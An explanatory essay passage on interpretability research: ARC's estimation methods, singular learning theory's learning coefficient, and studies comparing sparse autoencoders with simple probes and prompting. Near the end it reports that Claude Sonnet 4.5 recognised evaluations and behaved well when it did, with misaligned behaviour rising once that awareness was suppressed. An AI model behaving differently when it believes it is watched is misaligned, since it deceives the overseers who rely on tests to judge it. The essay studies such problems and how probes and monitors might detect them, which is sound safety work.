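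Most of the parts don't exist yet. ARC still needs estimators for many more kinds of network and tools that recognise structure during training. It also needs a way to handle real inputs, such as everything people type into ChatGPT, which no formula describes. Finally, it needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour, the lack of which also limits formal proofs.

In Neyman and colleagues' version of the matching sampling principle for this route, every training algorithm has an explaining algorithm that runs alongside it and takes at most a constant multiple of its time. They argue that if finding the explanation cost as much as training the model, paying twice as much in total would be well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

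The first trained network they seriously attempted was an MLP with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer of weights. They don't expect cumulant propagation to work even for this network. In a random network, the low-order cumulants matter most, so they can safely drop the rest. But training can produce weights that combine the neurons so that a high-order relationship dominates the output, and dropping it then makes the estimate wrong. Their alternative is to write the network as a polynomial in its inputs and take the coefficients from the explanation. In November 2025 they reported substantial progress but no solution.

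In older work on trained models, ARC tested white-box methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* reports that they beat naive sampling on small language models with one to four layers. Sampling that deliberately seeks out rare outputs did better still, so there was not yet a practical reason to use the white-box methods. The team then turned to random networks, where it could develop the theory.

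Some researchers who share ARC's taste for mathematics object that ARC works backwards from a distant goal. It tries to build the pieces a complete solution would require without first studying real networks to learn which pieces are natural. In physics, they argue, the most useful mathematics grew out of regularities already observed in magnets and other materials. Someone who had tried to write a theory of all possible magnet-like systems would probably have got nowhere. Trained networks may likewise have properties that make them much easier to analyse than arbitrary networks, and a theory that assumes nothing about the network can't use those properties.

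ARC's researchers reply that they do work on small systems, but to learn what happens when they put their ideas into practice rather than to test assumptions about large models. Neyman and colleagues add that the matching sampling principle gives them a standard they used to lack for judging whether a method is good enough. Winer says they still learn something important from each new kind of network they work on.

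The standard is an improvement, and the contest shows that outsiders can use it. But most of the progress so far has been on random networks, and success on those is little evidence against the objection, which concerns what training adds. The lost person-year is also an example of what the critics feared, since the researchers were pursuing a conjecture they valued mainly for its place in the plan. AlgZoo is a better response because its networks are trained, small enough to study completely, and still unsolved.

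### A result that would be useful

Matching sampling on the network with 432 weights would be the first good evidence that this approach can be made to work on trained networks. It wouldn't answer the complaint that the mathematics is of no practical use, because anyone who wants to know how accurate that network is can run it.

An answer would have to involve a failure that sampling misses. One possible test would use a trained network that plays a board game, where the possible inputs are easy to specify, and that blunders about once in ten million positions. ARC's researchers would get as much computation as 100,000 runs of the network, plus whatever they had declared in advance for finding the explanation. Ordinary sampling with 100,000 runs would have a 99 per cent chance of finding no blunders. The researchers would publish their estimate of the blunder rate, and someone would then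 run the network on a billion positions to check it. That run should produce about 100 blunders, enough to measure the true rate to within about 10 per cent.

If the estimate were accurate to within a factor of two, and neither targeted sampling nor a direct search for bad positions matched it with the same total compute, ARC would have learned something about a trained network that its developers could not have learned with less compute. If the developers then trained the network against the estimate and a second billion runs showed fewer blunders, the mathematics would have helped improve a system that somebody uses.

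## Singular learning theory applied to language models

ARC's methods have yet to work on trained networks. Researchers already use singular learning theory to measure trained language models, but their measurements go beyond what its theorems cover. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. For example, if a neuron's output weight is zero, as with the idle neuron in the first section, its input weight can take any value without changing the network's output.

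### Free energy and the learning coefficient

Training normally ends with a single set of weights. A Bayesian learner instead gives a probability to every possible set, and shifts that probability towards the sets that fit the data. How much of it a region W of weights receives depends on the region's free energy,

F_n(W) = −log ∫_W e^(−n·L_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where n is the number of training examples, L_n(w) is the average loss on them, and φ(w) is the probability density before the learner has seen any data. The lower the free energy, the more probable the region. Watanabe proved that for large n, under some technical conditions, the free energy around a minimum w* is

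F_n ≈ n·L_n(w*) + λ log n,

plus smaller terms. The learning coefficient λ measures how degenerate the minimum is, meaning how freely one can change the weights near it without raising the loss. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε goes to zero. A smaller λ means that more of the nearby weights are almost as good.

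If a model has one weight w and its loss is w², the loss stays below ε for w between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the first range is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide. A learner with n examples can't reliably distinguish losses that differ by less than about 1/n, so 0.0001 is roughly the right ε for 10,000 examples. The penalty λ log n is then 4.6 for w² and 2.3 for w⁴.

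A regular model with d weights, each with an independent effect on the output, has a learning coefficient λ of d/2. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that λ can be smaller in other models.

The formula implies that a Bayesian learner can switch suddenly from one solution to another. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50. Ignoring the smaller terms, the first is more than 20 billion times as probable as the second after 40,000 examples, but after 45,000 the second is about 2 billion times as probable as the first. This is why researchers thought λ might reveal stages in the training of real networks.

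### Sampling around the trained weights

Nobody knows how to calculate λ exactly for a language model. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced a way to estimate a local version of it. A program starts at the trained weights w* and takes many small random steps. Each step also moves the weights slightly downhill and pulls them back towards w*. The estimate is

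λ̂ = nβ · (average loss during the walk − loss at w*),

where β sets how strongly the loss steers the walk. If there are many ways to change the weights harmlessly, the walk stays at low loss and the estimate is small. Ignoring the pull towards w*, the average loss on such a walk is 1/(2nβ) when the loss is w² and 1/(4nβ) when it is w⁴, so the estimate gives 1/2 and 1/4, as it should.

With a real transformer, several assumptions of the theorem no longer hold:

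- The theorem concerns a minimum of the loss, but researchers apply the estimate throughout training, when the weights are probably not at one.
- It describes a Bayesian learner, and gradient descent is a different procedure.
- It holds in the limit of unlimited data. In the main language-model experiments, nβ was around 23 to 30, so the loss steered the walk only as strongly as a few dozen examples would steer a Bayesian learner.
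- It assumes independent examples, whereas a language model learns from overlapping stretches of the same text. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested this and found that it made little difference.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), cite Furman and Lau's *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) as evidence that the estimate has been accurate in some cases where the true value is known. They can't vouch for the values for transformers, but they have some confidence in the order, so if one attention head scores higher than another, its true coefficient is probably higher too.

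### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with about 3 million weights, two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. They estimated λ at many points during training and marked a boundary wherever the estimate briefly levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the model between those boundaries.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which tokens tend to follow each single token |
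| 900–6,500 | It began to use the positions of tokens, and learned common sequences of three or four |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads started to form, while the estimate of λ fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model got better at using earlier text |
| 17,000 onwards | The researchers found no significant change |

Networks trained from other random seeds went through similar stages. The approach, which its proponents call developmental interpretability, doesn't require knowing in advance what the model will learn.

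But a researcher who fixes the boundaries first and then looks for changes is likely to find something in every interval. This is less of a concern here because the measures of induction heads came from earlier work by other researchers, and because Hoogland and colleagues reported the interval in which they found nothing. A stricter test would place boundaries at random many times and count how often the same measures lined up with them equally well, much like the comparisons with random networks in the second section.

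They also trained a second, smaller transformer to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Late in training, it kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on prompts with unusually large numbers. The estimate of λ fell during the same period, likely in part because many weights in the normalisation layers went to zero, so changing other weights no longer affected the output. A developer who watched only the ordinary loss would have seen steady improvement.

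### Attention heads with different histories

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimated a separate coefficient for each of the 16 attention heads in the same kind of language model, by letting only that head's weights move during the walk. The 16 curves started out similar and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm grouped them by shape, and the groups matched what the heads do: two previous-token heads, one that attends to the current token, two induction heads, and eleven that mostly memorise common sequences. Among the memorising heads, those with higher coefficients had memorised more sequences.

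Wang, Hoogland and colleagues then repeated the measurement on computer code instead of ordinary text. Because code repeats variable names and syntax, they expected induction heads to have higher coefficients on it and memorising heads lower ones, and the results matched. The two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code, so they predicted that it specialised in patterns typical of code. When they ablated each head, the tokens whose predictions worsened most involved more punctuation and special characters for that head than for the other. This answers the storytelling complaint better than the match between clusters and head types does, because the prediction could have failed and they tested it with a different method from the one that led to it.

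The measurements also led the researchers to a new circuit. Several first-layer heads seemed to lose information about simple sequences midway through training, although ablation showed that they still helped to predict sequences. The researchers guessed that these heads had begun to support a second-layer head that closes brackets. Path patching confirmed this for nested brackets, where cutting the connection raised the loss from about the point in training they had expected. For unnested brackets, the connection had little effect by the end of training.

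### What simpler measurements would have shown

The obvious baseline for the learning coefficient is the Hessian trace, which adds up how sharply the loss curves upwards along each weight. The two take a similar amount of computation to estimate, but estimates of the trace depend less on the setup. The trace's theoretical weakness is that it doesn't always distinguish a loss that rises away from its minimum from one that is flat. With a single weight w, the loss w² has a curvature of 2 at its minimum, but w⁴ has a curvature of zero, the same as a loss that doesn't depend on w.

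In practice the trace detected two of the same boundaries, at 900 and 8,500 steps, but missed the one at 6,500. It partly separated the types of heads in the first layer, but the groups in the second layer were ambiguous, and its curves were noisier. In the linear-rule model, Hoogland and colleagues found that curvature statistics did not reveal clear stages. Ablation scores also distinguished several types of heads in the language model. The researchers had to classify the heads by their attention patterns and the effects of ablation to confirm that the clusters were right.

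Simpler methods would have shown much of this, though less cleanly. The best argument for λ is that researchers can use it to decide where to look, as they did with the bracket circuit. But λ has more settings to tune than the trace, and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues say that tuning them matters, so readers have to trust that nobody chose the settings because they gave the tidiest curves.

Newer work uses the same sampling for other purposes. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) relates λ to how far one can compress a network, using a version of the random walk that adapts its step sizes. The estimate would help developers who compress models only if it took less work than compressing a model and measuring the loss. *Exceptional Expectations* (2025), a set of slides, describes susceptibilities, which measure how the average of a quantity over the sampled weights responds to a small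 disturbance. Researchers have used them to detect induction circuits.

### Whether the theory explains generalisation

Introductions to singular learning theory have often presented it as an explanation of why neural networks generalise, and not only as a measuring tool. A polynomial with 500,000 coefficients fitted to 50,000 data points will probably predict new points very badly, but a neural network with 500,000 weights trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits predicts new ones well. The theory seems to explain the difference. With enough data, a Bayesian learner favours regions with a low λ, those regions contain simple functions, and simple functions generalise.

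In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) objects that nothing in the theory guarantees that a low λ implies a simple function. Suppose a model with one weight, w, outputs (1 − w²)·z(x), where z is a jagged curve. If the data follow z, the best weight is 0, the squared error grows like w⁴, and λ is 1/4. If the data follow a flat line at zero, the best weight is 1 or −1, the squared error grows like the square of the distance from it, and λ is 1/2. The jagged curve has the lower λ, although anyone would call the flat line simpler.

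Skalse's example was a polynomial model with 15 parameters. Daniel Murfet, who has led much of the work on language models, questioned the details in his reply but agreed that such models exist. Another defender, who had written an introduction to the theory, called the example pathological and expected λ and simplicity to go together in practice. Skalse expects this too for neural networks, but he argues that it would be an extra assumption about them, and that the explanation would come from this assumption. He thinks networks generalise because far more settings of their weights produce simple functions than complicated ones.

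He also objects to the limit of unlimited data, because classical statistics already explains why models generalise there. Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, adds that the formula's errors at realistic amounts of data could be enormous for models with many weights, and that the formula requires exact degeneracy. For example, a loss of w⁴ + 0.001w² has a λ of 1/2, because w² dominates very close to zero, but a learner with 10,000 examples could hardly distinguish it from w⁴, for which λ is 1/4. One can reply that the value at a realistic scale is what matters, and the estimate measures something at a finite scale, but the theorem then offers less support for interpreting the estimate.

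Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than data can generalise at all. He conceded that it "doesn't supply any deep reason" why neural networks in particular do so on natural data, though he thinks it usefully reduces that question to why networks trained on such data have a low λ. He saw the theory's present value in explaining sudden changes during training, and accepted that some popular accounts had misled readers. In a comment on Skalse's post, Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested opening the post with the gap between what people want to know and what the theory currently covers, so that readers would be less surprised that it addresses a different question from theirs.

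The difference between trying to explain generalisation and having explained it is still easy to miss. One summary of Jesse Hoogland's talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), published by the talk's host, FAR.AI, says the theory "seeks to understand and predict" generalisation. Another says it "explains why neural networks generalize", though Murfet had conceded two years earlier that it did not yet do so. The experiments on stages and heads don't depend on that claim, but they do require the estimate to track something real, and the bracket circuit is some evidence that it does.

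### Hironaka's theorem in a week

Watanabe's proof relies on Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem that singularities can always be resolved in shapes defined by polynomials over number systems such as the real numbers. Singularities are the places where a curve or surface crosses itself or comes to a point. MathWorld describes a resolution as a map that replaces those points with better-behaved geometry and usually leaves the smooth parts alone.

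The loss x⁴ + y⁴ shows how a substitution helps to find the learning coefficient λ. Setting y = tx turns the loss into x⁴(1 + t⁴). The bracket is never zero, so only the power of x matters. The substitution also scales areas by a factor of |x|, so λ is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, where the 4 comes from the loss and the second 1 from the scaling. Adding 1/4 for each weight gives the same answer. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that some sequence of substitutions works even where the valleys of a loss cross in complicated ways.

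In October 2026 the safety company Resolution announced that it had written this theorem in the proof checker Lean. Resolution's founders include Murfet, Hoogland and Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, one researcher worked with AI agents on a short plan that people could follow and a detailed one of 112 pages. An orchestrating agent then assigned the steps to other agents, which worked out the mathematics, wrote the Lean code and checked that the project stayed on track. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 in computing and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean.

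### What cheaper mathematics changes

Part of the complaint that the mathematics is useless is about wasted effort. Spending years on a theorem that may never be useful is a large risk, but if the same work takes a week, a small chance of usefulness may justify it. Finding out that a conjecture is false, as ARC's stronger one was, also takes less time.

Resolution has already used its library to extend parts of singular learning theory. Clark quotes the company as hoping that automating more of the theory will help it understand sampling better, and then shape how models learn. Sampling is a sensible place to begin, because the gap between the theory and the experiments is largest there.

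But people had known for six decades that Hironaka's theorem was true, and a formal version changes none of the estimates for attention heads. Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether the statement describes a trained transformer. Even the checking needs some care, and *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, recommends a set of tests for AI-written code before anyone relies on it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that formalising everything as quickly as possible would be "at best, a waste of resources" if done badly.

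In December 2026, Bhatt and Kollár's *Resolutions* released 4.5 million lines of Lean from an anonymous sender that prove resolution of singularities in positive and mixed characteristic. These settings include number systems in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. The losses of neural networks are functions of real numbers, so this proof is less relevant to Watanabe's theory, which needs only the case that Hironaka had already settled.

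AI could write the argument for bounding each new kind of network, but that would not resolve the difficulties described in the earlier sections either. Worst-case errors would still compound from layer to layer, and researchers would be no closer to a formula for honest advice.

A more useful theorem would bound the error in the estimate of λ for weights that are not at a minimum and a random walk of practical length. Researchers would then know which differences between heads to believe, and they could test the bound on simple networks whose true coefficients they know. A developer would still need a reason to run the estimate, such as a case where it detected a harmful change during training before curvature measurements or ordinary tests did. The experiment with the small transformer that got worse on unusual prompts comes closest, but testing the model on such prompts would also have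 caught the problem.

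## Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods

Researchers have asked far more often whether a simpler method would do as well as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) than whether one would do as well as the learning coefficient. Much of the field worked on SAEs in 2024, and by early 2025 several teams had tested them against much simpler tools.

### Training an SAE

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x, a list of a few thousand numbers, and computes a value for every feature in the dictionary, setting values below a threshold to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its value and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Gradient descent adjusts both halves, including the directions, to make this loss small:

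‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second adds a penalty of λ for every active feature. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used SAEs with about 131,000 features, of which only about ten were active at a time.

The choice of λ affects which features the SAE uses. In the earlier example of a French page with code in it, French is (1, 0), code is (−0.5, 0.87) and the page is their sum, (0.5, 0.87). Using both features reconstructs the page exactly, for a loss of 2λ. Using only one leaves an error of about 0.75, for a loss of about 0.75 + λ, and using neither gives a loss of about 1. If λ is 0.1, these losses are 0.2, 0.85 and 1, so using both features is best. If λ is 0.6, they are 1.2, 1.35 and 1, so using neither is best.

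The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't measure whether its features are meaningful. Researchers hope that an SAE can reconstruct activations from a few features only if its dictionary contains the concepts the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four SAE designs they tried recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, despite accounting for about 71 per cent of the variance. So a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

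Readable features were supposed to help with detection and steering. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, including some that match the training labels by chance. A probe limited to a few readable features should pick up fewer of these chance matches, and so should work better on unfamiliar data. To steer a model, researchers set a feature to a high value while the model writes, and add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct so that the rest of the activation stays the same. Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and its model then brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations, as the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025).

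### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing SAEs on a task that developers care about, which is detecting from a model's activations whether a user wants something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 requests, taking the harmful and harmless ones from different public datasets. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and created harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking only how many words a harmful text contained. To test the probes on unfamiliar data, they used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals.

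The researchers scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar data. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

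Part of the problem was that the SAE discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar data. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.002 lower on familiar data than one trained on the original activation, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have struggled.

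The SAEs did help the researchers find a mistake in their training data. One of the features that best separated the two training datasets seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers fixed this before training the final probes, so the SAEs contributed to the linear probe's success. Even so, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, citing its own results and similar ones from other groups.

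### A hundred and thirteen more tasks

SAEs might have been a bad match for that one task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 113 others, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. It focused on conditions that are hard for ordinary probes: few examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and the earlier one, so the two are not fully independent.

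If researchers try many SAE probes and report the best, some of its advantage will be luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods for each task, and only then scored that method on the test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they ended up choosing an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement on average. When the labels were wrong or the test data came from a different distribution, validation scores were no longer a good guide, so they compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe and found that the SAE probe did worse on average.

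One task was to recognise the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the feature was not active on the French phrase, and its AUROC was only 0.64.

Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting requests related to biology. Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain this. When both SAE probes and ordinary probes could use only the last token of a prompt, the SAE probes outperformed the ordinary ones on 2.2 per cent of datasets. This rose to 19.6 per cent when the SAE probes could use the whole prompt, but fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes also had a good way of using it. In a forum post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say they repeatedly found a promising result for SAEs, looked hard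 for a stronger baseline, and saw the improvement disappear, although they "really wanted SAEs to win".

### Five hundred concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. Potts, who later defended interpretability against its sceptics, was a co-author. The study took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features in two Gemma models, a choice that should have favoured SAEs. Most of the rival methods learned each concept from 144 short examples, half of which contained it.

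For steering, they gave the model ten instructions per concept, using five to choose the steering strength and five for the final score. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The answer's overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c), or zero if any rating is zero. For example, an answer with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5.

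| Method | How it works | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Ask a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Train a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learn one direction for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
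| SAE, published label | Use the feature whose label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, chosen by examples | Use the feature that best separates the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Train a classifier on the activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Train a classifier on the words alone | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Choosing features by example instead of by label raised the SAEs' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad labels caused most of their failure at detection. Wu and colleagues accept that labelling explains at least part of the SAEs' poor performance. But a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's internals, scored almost as well as the improved SAEs. It may have benefited from the predictable wording of text written by a language model.

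Choosing better features didn't improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. A direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it may have little influence on what the model writes, like the idle neuron in the first section.

### What changed in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen got much better steering from SAEs on the larger Gemma model. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it was active, and looked for the tag that matched best. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed to have little influence on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. For topics from several of the forums, the SAEs scored around 0.6, about as well as LoRA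 had in AxBench. In the original test on this model, the SAEs had scored between 0.14 and 0.19.

Two of the differences between the studies probably don't explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen used much sparser SAEs, but found that less sparse ones steered about as well. They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, whereas they chose one for each feature. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept in AxBench too.

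Better labels helped, but so did the choice of features, because the selected features steered better than random ones even under their old labels. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and needed a feature for it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with all the features and kept those with a clear match. Both results can be right, since an SAE may have some features that steer well and still lack a good one for most of the concepts on a list. Like Wu and colleagues, a developer who wants to control a particular behaviour needs a feature for that specific purpose.

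The comparison with LoRA is also less even than it looks, because LoRA's score comes from the original AxBench concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new topics than on those concepts, possibly because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. Prompting still beat the SAEs, and the researchers could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* describes itself as a partial rebuttal, which is more accurate than its title.

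Their examples show what kind of answer can earn a good score. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered towards alcohol answered "Bonsoir", added a warning to drink responsibly, and scored 1.5. Asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered towards China recommended the Forbidden City and scored 0. The judge also made mistakes, such as giving no credit for including the concept when a model steered with a feature labelled "training" drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth.

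Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for products. They think the comparison with prompting is slightly unfair, because developers train models to follow prompts. That is a reasonable excuse if the question is how well SAEs capture concepts, but it won't matter to a developer who just wants the model to talk about baseball.

### The case against reverse engineering

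Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott draw a much wider conclusion in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that better tools won't help, because the problem is the attempt to explain a model from its smallest parts. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott see a large model as a similar complex system, with a huge number of weak connections that matter mostly in combination.

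Critics also argue that an explanation short enough to keep in mind is too short to capture an advanced model's behaviour. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billion times less. If so short a description were enough, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short description has to leave out rare cases, and those are often the dangerous ones.

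Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability so far "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to receive less money. Besides SAEs and saliency maps, they cite a study of the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla. DeepMind researchers worked for months to find the components behind one task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

The argument about length is a convincing objection to trying to explain a whole model, but not to seeking short answers to narrow questions. The linear probe for harmful intent consists of only a few thousand numbers, and it worked on unfamiliar data. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases still applies to the probe, since nobody knows which unusual requests it would miss.

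As an alternative, they recommend representation engineering, which starts from patterns across many neurons. They say they have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. On AxBench, linear artificial tomography, a method from the paper that introduced this approach, steered slightly worse than SAEs (0.127 against 0.165). This is only one method, but it shows that representation engineering can also do worse than simple baselines.

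Another objection would apply even if SAEs worked perfectly. Some researchers hoped to make a model safe by listing all its features and looking for dangerous ones. The forum essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that individual features are not dangerous in themselves. A feature for guns could belong to a model that helps people use them or to one that recognises a threat.

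### The case for urgency, and evidence of use

Amodei had argued the opposite a month before Hendrycks and Hiscott. He worries most about models that deceive people. He writes that testing a model's behaviour is least reliable for this problem, because it is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI, which would reveal a wide range of problems whether or not the model shows them in its behaviour. He expected this to take five to ten years, but thought that extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore set a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

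Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept all of this without changing their minds, because they dispute whether the project can succeed, not whether success would be valuable. Amodei's evidence that it can succeed was mostly scientific, such as the more than 30 million features that Anthropic had found in one of its models. He admitted that a gap remained between such findings and practical value. His main practical example was an exercise in which teams searched for a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model.

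A stronger example came later in 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes the case, which helped to change Nanda's mind. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests had fallen to 0 per cent, but the model had also become better at detecting tests, and it behaved well when it detected one. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that tracked whether it had detected a test, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

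This meets the first section's standard of changing a decision, or at least what the decision-makers knew. It would have been hard to do with a prompt, since telling a model that it isn't being tested may make it more suspicious. Steering can damage a model, so the 8 per cent means more if subtracting other directions of the same size doesn't have the same effect. The method was plain steering, which doesn't require an SAE or a circuit.

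Linear probes could be even easier to use in practice. A probe uses activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds only a few thousand multiplications per token, compared with billions for the model. Smith and colleagues expect developers to find many uses for probes as a low-compute way to monitor advanced models for unsafe behaviour. In a real product, users would keep looking for ways around the monitor, which is harder to handle than two unfamiliar jailbreaks.

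### Measurable tasks or full understanding

Nanda and colleagues want interpretability researchers to choose a "proxy task", an objective test that stands in for a larger goal such as detecting deception. A task is a good proxy if success on it would convince people that they were closer to the larger goal. Nanda and colleagues recommend trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complex only if those fail.

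The best argument for this comes from the team's own work on SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The accuracy improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned far more from predicting that SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar data, because that prediction could be wrong, and it mostly was. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda had already said that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead.

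Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He defends the aim of fully understanding how neural networks work, and says the field has made plenty of progress towards simpler circuits that pass strict tests of faithfulness. He mainly argues that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to decide between hypotheses that are hard to tell apart from the outside. For example, a model that behaves well because it is honest could pass the same tests as one that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested.

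This is a problem for proxy tasks, because researchers can usually score a task only if they already know the answer. To practise detecting deception, they have to use deception that they planted or have already caught, and a method that works on it may fail on kinds they have never seen. The Sonnet case partly supports both sides. A simple method was enough, as Nanda would expect, but behavioural tests had failed and someone had to look inside the model, as Gao would expect.

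One commenter on Gao's post objected that no human could fully understand such a system, because the world is very detailed and AI models inherit much of that detail. The commenter suggested Gao might settle for being able to answer any particular question, given enough time. That goal is more realistic, and it brings the two sides closer, because a list of particular questions with checkable answers is much like a list of proxy tasks.

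A critic of Nanda's post argued that scientists driven by curiosity often make the most important discoveries, and that Newton could hardly have planned how mechanics would change the world. Another commenter replied that the great majority of progress comes from small steps. Nanda and colleagues leave room for curiosity, but they advise researchers to limit their time exploring and then test their findings on a task. They don't claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop. So the disagreement is mostly about how long to pursue an idea that hasn't yet helped with anything measurable.

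### What beating a baseline proves

A tool that beats a strong baseline can still come with a false explanation, as the sentiment neuron did. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that recognised places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature distinguished ChatGPT's text from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation, and ChatGPT's texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. It would be wrong to conclude from the feature's performance on those texts that it had detected an artificial style.

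An explanation of a feature can also be correct without making the feature more useful than a simpler method. The feature for "living room" responds mainly to the English phrase and not to the idea of a living room, which explains why the probe failed in French. Checks on translations into 15 other languages supported this explanation. It is better than the feature's original label, but an ordinary probe still performs better.

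For the same reason, losing to a baseline doesn't show that an SAE's features are false. A linear probe learns from labelled examples of the concept it has to detect, while an SAE learns its features without labels. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage. Smith and colleagues became less sure in hindsight that a perfect SAE should have won their test.

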